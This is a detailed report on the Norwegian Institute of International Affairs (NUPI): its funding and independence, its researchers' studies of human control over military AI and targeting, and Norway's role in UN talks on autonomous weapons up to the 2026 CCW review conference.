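# The Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) on artificial intelligence and security

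## The institute, its funding and its technology researchers

The Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (Norsk utenrikspolitisk institutt, NUPI) is a research institute in Oslo that studies international politics and Norwegian foreign policy. The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, founded it in 1959. Its researchers draw on political science, anthropology, history and sociology, and they write on subjects including peacekeeping in Africa, Russian politics and the energy transition. A small group of them studies technology. The group began with cyber security and now also studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence, how states negotiate rules for it, and which states and companies control it.

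NUPI is legally a state administrative agency under the Ministry of Education and Research (Kunnskapsdepartementet), with special powers to earn income and keep its accounts outside the state budget. The ministry appoints the board, and the board appoints the director. Kari M. Osland has been director since September 2023. At the end of 2025, the institute had five research groups and seven centres that cut across them.

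For 2025 NUPI reported 71.8 staff-years of work and a turnover of NOK 154.3 million, roughly 15 million US dollars. The figures come from its entry in Forskningsrådet's *Arsrapport 2025 vedlegg 3 samfunnsvitenskapelige instituttene* (2026), an annex of reports from the social-science institutes that the Research Council of Norway (Forskningsrådet) supports. NUPI used NOK 22.1 million of core grant that year, which is general state support not tied to a particular project; the sum includes a top-up for institutes that take part in EU research. International sources brought in NOK 17.7 million and Norwegian contract research NOK 21.2 million. The Ministry of Education and Research (Kunnskapsdepartementet) also pays NUPI a smaller grant directly, NOK 6.441 million for 2026. The ministry's yearly allocation letter, *Tildelingsbrev 2026 til Norsk utenrikspolitisk institutt* (2025), requires NUPI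 to spend that money on informing the public, especially children and young people, about international affairs.

### Project money and the choice of subjects

Most of NUPI's income arrives with a project attached. NUPI's *Årsrapport 2023* (2024), the institute's annual report, breaks the income down by funder:

| Source of income | 2019 (NOK million) | 2023 (NOK million) | Share of 2023 income |
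|---|---|---|---|
| Research Council, projects | 33.8 | 54.9 | 37.3% |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | 38.3 | 47.0 | 32.0% |
| Research Council, core grant and strategic funds | 15.6 | 16.0 | 10.9% |
| Ministry of Defence | 7.0 | 11.4 | 7.7% |
| Foreign sources | 4.5 | 8.1 | 5.5% |
| Ministry of Education and Research, direct grant | 5.4 | 5.7 | 3.9% |
| Other | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.7% |
| Total | 108.7 | 147.0 | 100% |

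NUPI's income grew by about NOK 38 million over those four years. About nine tenths of the growth came from Research Council projects and the two ministries, while the core grant barely changed. NUPI also depends on these funders more than its peers do. Across Norway's social-science institutes, competitive Research Council money and other public sources each supply a little over a quarter of income, according to Forskningsrådet's *Årsrapport 2025 for forskningsinstitutter omfattet av retningslinjer for statlig grunnbevilgning* (2026). The years differ and the categories do not match NUPI's exactly, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain.

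Funders influence what NUPI studies mainly when researchers apply for money. The Research Council announces a call, researchers write proposals to fit it, and a few proposals are funded. Ministries more often want analysis of a question they already have. A subject that interests neither the council nor a ministry will probably go unstudied unless NUPI pays for the work from its core grant.

Technology research has been especially exposed to this. In its report for 2023, NUPI stated that its work on digitalisation had so far been funded entirely through projects that the technology researchers had won themselves, mainly from the Research Council and the foreign and defence ministries. The move from cyber security into AI was funded in the same way, and NUPI counted better access to funding programmes among the benefits of that move. By 2025 the position had eased somewhat, as AI and new technology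 were among the strategic priorities that NUPI supports from its core grant, using money it reserves for fields where outside funding may fall short. However, a considerable part of that money went to hiring specialists on the Middle East and Asia. Permanent staff can also apply to an internal scheme, STAIRS, for time to publish research that no outside funder has paid for.

The Foreign Ministry's part in NUPI's funding is likely to grow. Under a framework agreement for 2026–2030, the ministry orders studies from a pool of approved research suppliers as needs arise. It received 38 bids for seven sub-contracts, and NUPI came first in two, one on geopolitics and security policy and the other on emerging technologies in international politics and development. NUPI expects more assignments to follow, and the ministry will largely decide which questions they address.

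Contract research, in which a client orders a piece of work, already seems to be rising steeply. NUPI reported Norwegian contract income of NOK 3.3 million in 2023 and NOK 21.2 million in 2025. Part of the increase may come from how the institute classifies its projects, since the 2023 accounts treated most of them as grants, so the figures are not reliable evidence that commissioned studies grew sixfold. NUPI still has a clear incentive to earn outside money, because the Education Ministry judges its research partly on international income and national contract income. The ministry's other two measures are scientific publications and completed doctorates.

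NUPI's newest projects focus mainly on practical, Norwegian concerns. In late 2026 its *Projects & centres* listed INFRAPOL, on the governance of critical infrastructure, a study of how armed forces draw strategic lessons, and NSPACE, on Norway's exposure to great-power competition in space. The Research Council funds work with a less national focus, including DISCOVER, which studies what drives cooperation and conflict in the governance of space. DISCOVER is one of three projects that together brought NUPI almost NOK 32 million.

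### Independence

NUPI's statutes make it free and independent in all scholarly matters. The state owns the institute, so it is fair to ask how far this holds in practice, and NUPI's history gives some further reason to ask.

Three of its directors were prominent Labour politicians: John Sanness, who ran the institute from 1959 to 1983, Johan Jørgen Holst and Jan Egeland. Holst became director in 1983, took leave in 1986 to serve as defence minister, returned in 1989, and went on leave again the next year to be defence minister and later foreign minister. But the NUPI researchers Anders C. Sjaastad, John Kristen Skogan and Janne Haaland Matlary all served in centre-right or centrist governments. These ties seem to reflect closeness to a small country's foreign-policy establishment more than loyalty to one party. That closeness has faded at the top of the institute, where both directors since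 2012, Ulf Sverdrup and Osland, are researchers by background. Since 1996 the directorship, once a permanent post, has had a six-year term that can be renewed once.

In 2023 NUPI received two fifths of its income from the foreign and defence ministries, whose policies its researchers study. The board does not appear to regard this as a problem. In its report on 2021, it welcomed closer cooperation with both ministries and worried that the Research Council was offering less money.

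Several arrangements favour NUPI's independence. The ministry that oversees it is the one for education, which has no foreign policy to defend. Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Virksomhets- og økonomiinstruks for Norsk utenrikspolitisk institutt (NUPI)* (2025), the standing instruction in force since January 2026, makes the board the institute's highest authority, although it also requires the director to see that ministry decisions take effect. Staff elected two members of the board that sat from 2022 to 2025 and chose Osland. The allocation letter for 2026 sets broad goals and prescribes no research topics. The instruction also forbids NUPI to subsidise contract research from its state grants, but that rule serves fair competition and would do little to help a researcher under pressure from a client. Readers benefit more from the peer review that NUPI introduced in 2025 for its own reports and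 policy briefs, which previously had no such routine.

On balance, the formal rules protect researchers' conclusions reasonably well. They have much less effect on which questions get funded, where the ministries clearly matter; NUPI itself describes the market for its kind of research as limited. This does not show that a ministry has altered a finding, which would need evidence from the particular case. For work on military AI, it is sensible to check who funded a study and whether outside scholars reviewed it.

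### The Research Centre on New Technology

NUPI coordinates its technology research through its Research Centre on New Technology, which is part of the research group for security and defence. Research professor Niels Nagelhus Schia heads the centre and coordinates it with Lars Gjesvik. Two earlier names appear in staff profiles. The profile *Erik Reichborn-Kjennerud* includes an invitation from "NUPI's Cybersecurity Centre" to a June 2020 webinar on AI and security, and *Claudia Emilie Aanonsen* lists her former workplace as the Centre for Digitalisation and Cybersecurity Studies. Despite the centre's broader name, NUPI still described its research in early 2025 as "focusing primarily on the political dimension of cybersecurity". By then, AI had become a regular subject of its podcasts and meetings, including one with executives from Microsoft and from the organisation that manages Norway's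 sovereign wealth fund. The security and defence group had also set up a working group on AI in 2023 to develop new projects and consider the ethics of using AI in research.

Six researchers are the most important to NUPI's work on AI and security. The roles given here come from NUPI's pages, mainly from 2023 to 2025, and some may have changed by the end of 2026.

Schia works on cyber diplomacy, in which states negotiate how they may behave in cyberspace, and on the United Nations' role in it. He also leads DISCOVER, and NUPI announced him as head of an expert group on how AI can influence democratic elections. Gjesvik studies the private companies that own digital infrastructure, such as submarine cables, and how far states can use those companies' networks for their own ends. Karsten Friis writes on defence policy, NATO and conflict in cyberspace. Claudia Aanonsen, a doctoral fellow on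 the CYKNOW project, studies how officials and experts come to define cyber security as a policy problem.

Erik Reichborn-Kjennerud, who joined NUPI in 2010 and holds a doctorate in war studies from King's College London, has written most directly about AI in war. He wrote a 2020 report on human control over weapons and *The World According to Military Targeting*, which MIT Press published in 2025. Much of his work draws on science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people and technologies shape each other. STS scholars trace the people, institutions and ideas that made a technology what it is, rather than treating it as a neutral tool or an outside force acting on society. An article Reichborn-Kjennerud co-wrote on Terne, a Norwegian anti-submarine rocket, takes this approach. No one had asked for the weapon, yet armed forces later adopted it widely. The article attributes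 its success to the coalitions and stories that formed around it, rather than to a military need, as a conventional account would.

Gine Rønne Bolling joined NUPI as a junior research fellow in 2024. According to her NUPI staff profile, she wrote her master's thesis on the ethics and law of lethal autonomous weapons and previously researched autonomy in military systems at the Norwegian Defence University College and the Royal Norwegian Naval Academy.

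An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar signal matching its programming. The definition excludes a drone whose pilot picks each target, however advanced its electronics. Much of the dispute about autonomous weapons concerns "meaningful human control", a contested standard for how far people must understand and direct a weapon's use of force.

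States have debated autonomous weapons mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular kinds of arms, such as blinding lasers. The talks began in Geneva in 2014 and have continued since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

### TRUST

NUPI's largest institutional link to AI research is TRUST, the Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI. The University of Oslo, the technical research institute SINTEF and the Norwegian Computing Center (NR) lead the national centre, and Professor Arnoldo Frigessi of the University of Oslo directs it. The centre was established through an award made in 2025, according to NR's *Arsrapport 2025* (2026). When NUPI announced its role, it mentioned "major funding" but gave neither the total nor its own share.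 The centre's partners include public agencies for tax, health, transport and justice, several municipalities, banks and insurers, and companies such as Equinor, Norsk Hydro, Kongsberg Maritime and DNV.

NUPI is a junior partner in this consortium. Its task is to study how AI shifts power, specifically how democracies respond to disinformation, how AI affects organisations, and how states and corporations compete to control the technology. NUPI's research director, Halvard Leira, presented membership largely as a chance to learn from stronger technical groups and to launch new funding proposals, which seems realistic for a junior partner.

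In TRUST, as in the rest of its work, NUPI studies the politics of AI and does not build or test AI systems. The technology centre's publications cover topics such as internet governance at the UN, the cutting of a subsea cable at Svalbard, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. When a project needs computer science, a partner provides it, as the research centre SimulaMet does in GAIA, a joint study of digital value chains and national autonomy. NUPI's researchers are therefore well placed to explain how officers, diplomats and companies think about and use military AI, but engineers with access to a particular targeting system would have to judge whether it identifies targets reliably.

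## Conceptual studies of military AI and human control over weapons

Erik Reichborn-Kjennerud's *Meningsfull, menneskelig, kontroll?* (2020), a 30-page report in Norwegian, is NUPI's fullest argument about human control over weapons. Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons already agreed that people should keep some control over them, and many used the phrase "meaningful human control", though engineers, lawyers and officers meant different things by it. The report argued that most of the debate rested on a mistaken idea of how people and machines reach decisions together, which was a more basic problem than the differing definitions. Reichborn-Kjennerud worked from military doctrine and earlier scholarship, without interviewing operators or examining software, so his study could identify flawed thinking about control but not measure how often control fails.

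### Control as something people hand over

Engineers often rank systems by levels of automation, which measure how much of a decision the machine takes over. At level 10 the machine acts without the operator, while at levels 2 and 3 it only filters information or makes recommendations. Designers then divide the work on the assumption that people improvise better in confused situations and machines process more information faster. Military debate similarly describes a person as "in the loop" if they authorise each attack, "on the loop" if they supervise and can veto, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. This is still the usual way to discuss the subject in the United States, where the Pentagon distinguishes three levels of autonomy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

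Reichborn-Kjennerud rejects the view that control is a quantity people possess and can give up, so that whatever the machine gains the operator loses. He argues that people and machines change each other. He draws mainly on research in science and technology studies (STS), especially Lucy Suchman's studies of people working with machines, which traced actions to the interaction between the two rather than to either alone. In his example, someone who owns an axe sees a forest as timber, and has begun to think differently before deciding whether to cut anything down. Similarly, an officer may be free to reject a target that software recommends, but may have learned from that same software what a target looks like.

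Tools clearly influence which options people notice, as the axe example suggests, but it does not follow that a person never has control. Reichborn-Kjennerud accepts that the owner of the axe can still leave the tree standing.

He also complains that the debate focuses on "killer robots" and the moment of attack, and neglects the sensors, databases and analysis software that produce targets. Western armed forces already divide decisions among many people. Under what Norway calls *oppdragsbasert ledelse* (mission command), commanders keep central command and delegate execution to whoever understands the local situation best. A pilot rarely knows everything that headquarters knew when it chose the target. Reichborn-Kjennerud therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator has enough information at the final step. He would also ask whether people can understand and trust the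 choices that machines have prepared for them.

This is also why he rejects the "centaur" teams proposed by Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst. Scharre took the idea from chess, where humans and computers can play as partners, and hoped to combine machine speed with human common sense. Reichborn-Kjennerud argues that Scharre only adds the human to a faster machine as a moral safeguard, and that the two never really combine. He adds that chess has fixed rules, whereas Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, compared war to a game of cards.

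Research on automation gives the objection some support. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that giving a machine the tasks people are weak at tends to create new weaknesses, such as operators who stop paying attention. But experiments are needed to show whether a mixed team makes fewer mistakes than a person or a machine alone, and the 2020 report contains none.

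### The targeting cycle

Targeting is the military process of identifying, choosing and attacking targets and then assessing the result. It is Reichborn-Kjennerud's main case because a strike follows many earlier choices. He used the 2016 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine. The 2021 edition, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, also divides the process into six phases and sets out what staff must produce in each.

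In an invented example, a NATO force wants to stop an opponent from supplying its rocket launchers in a region with 3,000 buildings large enough to hold ammunition.

1. **Objectives and guidance.** The commander tells the staff to disrupt the supply of rockets, and they write a targeting annex to the operation plan. They adopt regular truck traffic at night as the sign of a depot, partly because software can count trucks.
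2. **Target development.** Software scores all 3,000 buildings from drone video and phone signals, and sends the 60 highest scorers to analysts. The analysts reject 20. A validation board with a legal adviser examines the other 40 and puts 30 on the joint target list. One of them is a warehouse where farmers load vegetables at night because it is cooler.
3. **Capabilities analysis.** Planning software matches each building to a weapon and estimates civilian casualties from records of where people live. The farmers live elsewhere, so the estimate for the warehouse is close to zero. Staff nominate 20 buildings.
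4. **Commander's decision.** The commander reads the 20 files and approves 12 strikes, including one on the warehouse.
5. **Mission planning and execution.** The air staff issue orders. A pilot finds a building that matches the file and attacks it.
6. **Assessment.** Image software classes the building as destroyed. Staff record a successful strike on a depot, and developers later use that record to train the software.

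People rejected 48 of the 60 buildings they saw, and a commander approved every strike. Nobody looked at the other 2,940 buildings, which may have included the real depot. The pilot had little left to decide on arrival. NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement and a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties afterwards. Either might have revealed the mistake, but only if somebody had looked beyond the data in the file.

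The example also shows a limit to the argument, because people decided to count trucks and chose the residence records. Much of what looks like a machine's influence in phase 4 comes from human decisions in phase 1 or 3, made by offices that an investigator could identify.

Reichborn-Kjennerud also suggests that targeting can come to drive the war it is supposed to serve. American special forces developed a cycle in which each raid yields intelligence for the next, so they attack partly to learn about the enemy. New patterns in the data then provide an endless supply of new targets. US Air Force doctrine warns of a similar problem, "blind target servicing". He leaves open whether commanders wanted this, drifted into it or became trapped in their own systems.

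### Deterrence and reassurance in Norway

The report's conclusion for Norway concerns nuclear weapons. Norway relies on NATO, and ultimately on American nuclear forces, to deter Russia, while also trying to reassure Russia that it poses no threat. Reichborn-Kjennerud argues that the underlying nuclear balance is stable only while the United States and Russia can each retaliate with weapons that survive a first strike. The United States was building command systems intended to connect every sensor, make the battlefield transparent and shorten the time from detection to attack. If these systems made everything visible, they would also expose the forces needed for retaliation.

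Even if the systems did not work as promised, a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might act early in a crisis, and shorter response times would make it more likely to misread a warning. Norway borders Russia, so it has good reason to worry about such a military advantage even when an ally holds it. He wanted an open Norwegian debate about which systems the country should have, and he wanted the armed forces to design their systems on the assumption that control operates in every phase.

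The reasoning is plausible and matters more to Norway than anything else in the report, but it is brief. He does not examine how well submarines or mobile missiles can evade detection, or which Norwegian decisions would unsettle Russia most, so he identifies a danger without estimating how large it is.

### Law and responsibility

Even if people and machines share control at every stage, a court still has to find someone responsible. The 2020 report discusses this only briefly. Reichborn-Kjennerud writes that when a person does not understand the machine-made choices behind a decision, it makes little difference whether that person presses the button, except for assigning legal responsibility. Anyone drafting a law would be concerned mainly with that exception. He also sees no obstacle in principle to trusting machines as soldiers trust one another. However, a commander can question and punish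 a soldier who abuses that trust, and has no equivalent remedy against software.

Bode, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, calls a very similar theory "distributed agency" and takes the legal problem more seriously. International law needs human beings it can assign duties to, and an operator with little real influence may end up being blamed for the whole system, a position that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Bode recommends that armed forces map where their personnel interact with AI, decide where heavy machine influence is acceptable, and write guidelines accordingly. They might, for example, accept it for sorting data but not for nominating targets. Bode and Reichborn-Kjennerud both start from STS, so their agreement does not independently confirm the theory.

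In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Jovana Davidovic (2025), a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and the University of Iowa, argues that most policy proposals rely on meaningful human control or "appropriate human judgment" without separating the many ways people can exercise either. Davidovic thinks policymakers should state why they want a person involved, what kind of involvement they want, and exactly what the policy governs. The answers can then guide where an armed force places people and what information it gives them (PRIO, 2025).

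In the invented case, preventing an attack on civilians requires an analyst in phase 2 with time and other sources of evidence, while accountability requires a named commander in phase 4. Neither person can fill the other's role, and a requirement for "a human in the loop" would not distinguish between them. A law could also oblige staff to examine a random sample of the buildings that the software had passed over. Reichborn-Kjennerud's theory is therefore compatible with regulation, but regulators, who now tend to look for one general standard, would need several specific duties. His work helps to show which phases those duties should cover, though Davidovic's is more useful for writing them.

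Governments have not agreed on a general standard for human control over weapons. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", NATO refers to appropriate levels of judgment and care, and 42 states called for meaningful human control in September 2025.

The best empirical test of that phrase comes from weapons that armed forces have used for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode 2021) summarises a study by Bode and Tom Watts of 28 air defence systems and of notable failures, including the shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner, flight PS752, in January 2020. At least 89 states have air defence systems. Bode and Watts found that operators lacked a working understanding of the targeting process, an adequate picture of the situation and time to think. They concluded that states were coming to accept this reduced role as normal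 without debating it.

These findings support Reichborn-Kjennerud's view that a person at the end of the process may control very little. They fit less well with his wish to move attention away from that stage, since much of what Bode and Watts found concerns the difficulties operators face there. In his account, the engineers see automatic air defence as a simple, bounded task that needs relatively little human control, but the record of accidents suggests that it needs more than they assumed.

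### The software claims since 2020

In the 2020 report, Reichborn-Kjennerud wrote that deep neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, are inherently opaque because they change themselves and nobody can open them to see how they reached an answer. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) still list opacity among the known limits of military AI in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). But they describe a current shortage of methods for judging when systems will fail, which is a narrower claim than permanent opacity. Reichborn-Kjennerud's explanation was also partly wrong. Developers choose the training data and the goal, and a network does not normally keep rewriting itself after training.

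He suggested cautiously that opacity might make such networks unattractive for analysing targets, but Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that armed forces already use AI to nominate and rank targets, for example by flagging a person whose daily movements resemble those of existing suspects. An Israeli system reportedly used phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reached a particular place. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had acquired an AI-enabled warfighting system, and an American start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a strike. Much of this evidence comes from journalists and company advertising, so it is better evidence that armed forces want these tools than of how well they work.

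A review in Inside Story of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* describes the US military's decade of work on AI targeting tools. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, held from the start that humans must make the final decisions. If Reichborn-Kjennerud is right, that condition alone provides little protection.

His broader prediction, that learning software would influence what armed forces see and therefore what they do, has held up best. Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Bode cites research showing that this bias grows under pressure and stress, which are normal in war. There is less evidence of AI setting the overall aims of a campaign, which Blanchard and Bruun consider more an aspiration than a reality.

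The moment of attack has become more important again. Bode refers to reports that Ukraine uses loitering munitions that circle and then strike without human approval in the final stage. Sari (2026) observes that autonomous systems have so far mostly attacked clearly military objects, such as missiles and aircraft, away from civilians, but expects machine learning to let them attack more kinds of targets in more kinds of places. Regulators who followed the 2020 report too closely could neglect the weapons themselves.

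In practice, autonomous weapons and software that advises people need separate rules. For an autonomous weapon, Blanchard and Bruun point to limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of use. For advisory software, the main concern is whether users can challenge, correct or ignore its advice. The division is not fixed, since the American Patriot missile system has both a manual mode and one in which it fires by itself.

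Reichborn-Kjennerud often uses "autonomous systems" imprecisely, for sensor networks, command software and weapons alike. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) criticises this habit across the literature and sorts military AI into types with different uses and problems. Its examples of imprecise writing include a 2025 work by Davidovic that itself calls for clearer categories.

### Technology and war beyond the control debate

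The 2020 report came out during a longer NUPI project that Reichborn-Kjennerud led from 2017 to 2022. NUPI's *Science, technology and warfare of the future* describes a study of how technology changes the way people perceive the world and act in it. The study focused on AI and autonomous systems, and on digitisation and cyber security. The researchers rejected both technological determinism, the belief that inventions follow their own path and reshape society, and the belief that culture, politics and money explain everything about a technology. Their first report, on AI, robots and future warfare, was an exploratory search for good questions.

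The chapter *Krig i en verden av fremmed intelligens* ("War in a world of alien intelligence") (Reichborn-Kjennerud, 2022) criticises political scientists for treating technology, war and politics as separate things that act on one another. It applies the 2020 argument about engineers to political scientists.

Reichborn-Kjennerud and Andersen (2022) apply the approach to the Terne rocket in *The unsolicited rocket* and credit the rocket's success to the coalitions and stories around it. A separate organisational history, *The making of Terne*, supports much of this. Norway normally bought such equipment abroad, and the defence research establishment and its allies spent seven years winning over initially reluctant naval officers, officials and politicians.

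According to the same history, experts in the late 1950s regarded Terne as one of the best anti-submarine weapons in the world. This complicates the NUPI account, because the rocket's performance helps to explain why navies kept it, though persuasion may explain why Norway built it. Comparing Terne with an equally good weapon that failed for lack of supporters would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, Terne had large consequences. FFI (2022), the establishment that invented it, traces Norway's later Penguin and Naval Strike Missile to Terne, though FFI is describing its own success.

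Reichborn-Kjennerud's 288-page book *The World According to Military Targeting* (2025) argues that targeting has grown from a military practice into a self-sustaining worldview in which people can think about security only through military supremacy and endless war. The 2020 report had already used the historian Paul Edwards's term "closed world" for command systems that refer only to themselves, and the book extends that idea to a century of warfare.

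A favourable, unsigned review in India's World, *The World According to Military Targeting (2025), By Erik Reichborn-Kjennerud*, outlines the history of military targeting. It starts with American air planners between the world wars, who treated an enemy society as a system with critical parts, then covers the computerised scoring of villages in Vietnam and the satellite and signals intelligence of the War on Terror. Reichborn-Kjennerud contends that targeting produces enemies as well as destroying them, because analysts turn uncertain data into definite opponents. The reviewer praises this as the book's most distinctive idea and does not dispute it.

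An obvious objection to the thesis is that the institutions that select targets also keep no-strike lists, require legal review and count civilian deaths. Reichborn-Kjennerud could fairly reply that such rules restrain individual strikes but do not change the habit of looking for targets. But if every restraint counts as part of the worldview, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the thesis. The claim that analysts' methods influence whom they identify as an enemy is easier to check and more convincing.

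Reichborn-Kjennerud's current project, "From Lessons to Strategic Choices", brings his approach closer to Norwegian policy. He leads it from 2026 to 2028 with Claudia Aanonsen and Rita Augestad Knudsen of NUPI and Dan Öberg of the Swedish Defence University, and Norway's Ministry of Defence funds it. According to NUPI, the team will study how armed forces decide what the lessons of the war in Ukraine are, and how those lessons then affect long-term defence planning in Norway and Sweden, rather than what Norway should learn from the war. They also hope to help the Norwegian forces "learn the right way", which will require a standard for telling good lessons from bad ones. His earlier work offers many reasons to distrust military knowledge but few such standards, so this project will be a harder test of his approach than another critique would be.

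## Studies of UN talks on autonomous weapons and on state conduct in cyberspace

Norway has taken part in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons since they began in 2014. It first asked whether such weapons could ever be lawful, favoured a political declaration in 2019, and by 2025 wanted negotiations on an instrument that would prohibit some systems and restrict others. NUPI's studies of UN diplomacy deal mostly with separate talks on how states behave in cyberspace.

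### What Norway has asked for

Norway's *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), its opening statement in Geneva, set aside highly automatic weapons already in use because Norway considered them to be under meaningful human control, given the tight limits on where and when they operated. Norway was concerned about "fully autonomous" weapons, which would attack targets, including people, without such control. It questioned whether such a weapon could tell that a soldier was trying to surrender, or weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, as a commander must. It also feared that nobody could be held responsible if an attack by one broke the law. The statement did not call for a ban or a treaty.

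Leaving out existing weapons made the subject more manageable, but Bode and Watts's study of air defence seems to weaken the reason Norway gave for doing so. Air defence systems are probably the clearest example of highly automatic weapons with tight limits.

Dyrud, Bårdsen and colleagues (2022) trace what ministers said in the following years in *Autonome våpensystemer*. They were law students at the University of Oslo writing for the Norwegian Red Cross. Most were new to the subject, but they quote the official letters and answers at length. In 2018 the foreign minister, Ine Eriksen Søreide, told parliament that weapons that cannot be used in line with humanitarian law must count as prohibited. The next year 640 academics signed a petition against "killer robots", and a state secretary replied that Norway viewed favourably a political declaration with guidelines for such weapons.

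In 2021 the Socialist Left Party proposed that Norway lead efforts towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Søreide shared the party's concern about these weapons. She wrote that lawful use required meaningful human control, and that Norway and like-minded states doubted whether fully autonomous weapons could ever comply with international law. But she warned against calling for a ban while states disagreed and nobody knew what the technology would make possible. She also opposed national rules that would limit what Norwegian arms companies could develop with foreign partners.

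The Ministry of Defence had been more candid in 2020, when it objected to a government-appointed committee's recommendation that Norway's sovereign wealth fund exclude companies that make autonomous weapons. The ministry said people could then argue that Norway should not buy such weapons either. Most of parliament's finance committee also opposed the exclusion, because the weapons had no agreed definition. The minority answered that Norway had put cluster munitions on the fund's exclusion list four years before any treaty banned them.

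A Labour-led government took office in Norway in October 2021 and promised "necessary initiatives" to regulate autonomous weapons, but it moved slowly at first. In March 2022, 23 states pledged to work together to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal requirements. Norway did not join them. Anniken Huitfeldt, by then foreign minister, said in May that the government was still working out its priorities, that the pledge overlooked differences between national positions, and that Norway preferred to work through the CCW. She did not rule out joining initiatives elsewhere if progress required it.

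Norway's position shifted most clearly in 2023. In its *1C* statement on conventional weapons, delivered in the General Assembly's First Committee, Norway called for weapons with autonomous functions to remain under meaningful human control. It supported the "two-tier approach", in which states prohibit some systems outright and regulate the rest. It also co-sponsored Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons, which led to the General Assembly's first action on the subject. Two years earlier Søreide had treated immature technology as a reason to wait, but Norway now argued that states had a "window of opportunity" to set rules before the technology matured. Norway moved towards regulation even though the war in Ukraine had begun in between, which Dyrud and colleagues had thought would strengthen the case against accepting stricter limits than Norway's military opponents did.

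In March of the following year, Norway (2024) told the weapons expert group that whatever it recommended should be suitable for a legally binding instrument. The group's mandate was to develop elements of an instrument without deciding its legal status, so Norway was asking it to draft as if for a treaty. Norway, Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg submitted a joint working paper on such elements.

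Norway's *1C* statement of 2025 went further, describing the "rolling text", the chair's running draft of those elements, as a sufficient basis for completing the group's work. It also called for the CCW's next review conference to move states towards negotiating an instrument. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) likewise described the draft as sufficient and said that it followed the two-tier approach. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign, reported that the 42 states behind the joint statement were ready to negotiate.

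Norway has said more about the form of the rules than about their content. In its 2024 statement, it took note of the UN Secretary-General's call to prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. However, Norway holds that existing law already limits the use of such weapons, and that an instrument should clarify those limits. Prohibiting only these weapons would add fairly little to existing law. The new duties would have to come from the second tier, but Norway gives few details about it in its speeches and never explains in them what an operator must know or be able to do for human control to count as meaningful.

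### The 2026 review conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the weapons expert group's last year. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number of states willing to negotiate from the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a UN (2026) transcript of a preparatory meeting. On the last day of the session, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that resistance from the two countries might prevent any agreement. Consensus required compromise, and critics considered the adopted report heavily diluted.

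The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia held it up on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported it early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count at the halfway point.

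*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. By Thursday evening the important words were all in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. Delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday the draft first proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

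States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status are undecided. They could still adopt it as a binding protocol at a later CCW meeting if no state objects. In *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the talks will run until 2028 and blames Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations. Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. But his details of the final night are almost all about Russia, so the case against the United States rests more on the earlier rounds of drafting and the September session.

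The result fell short of what Norway had wanted in 2025. It contains no commitment to negotiate, and the conference deleted the words describing the two-tier approach. Norway now faces the choice that Huitfeldt left open in 2022. Løvold argues that serious states will have to work outside the CCW, as states did when they wrote the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, both of which Norway regards as great successes. The CCW's advantage is its membership, which the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* puts at 128 parties, including all the major military powers. A treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind the countries that worry Norway most, but it could settle what Norway and its closest partners may buy. Russia and the United States also seem unlikely to accept prohibitions in the CCW by 2028.

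### NUPI and the weapons talks

No documentary evidence shows that NUPI influenced any of these positions. Norway's statements of 2014, 2023, 2024 and 2025 do not cite the institute. Dyrud and colleagues' history of the policy covers opposition parties, ministries, the Red Cross and the academics' petition, but not NUPI. For their own work, they consulted the Foreign Ministry's legal department, the defence research establishment FFI and a specialist at the Norwegian Defence University College.

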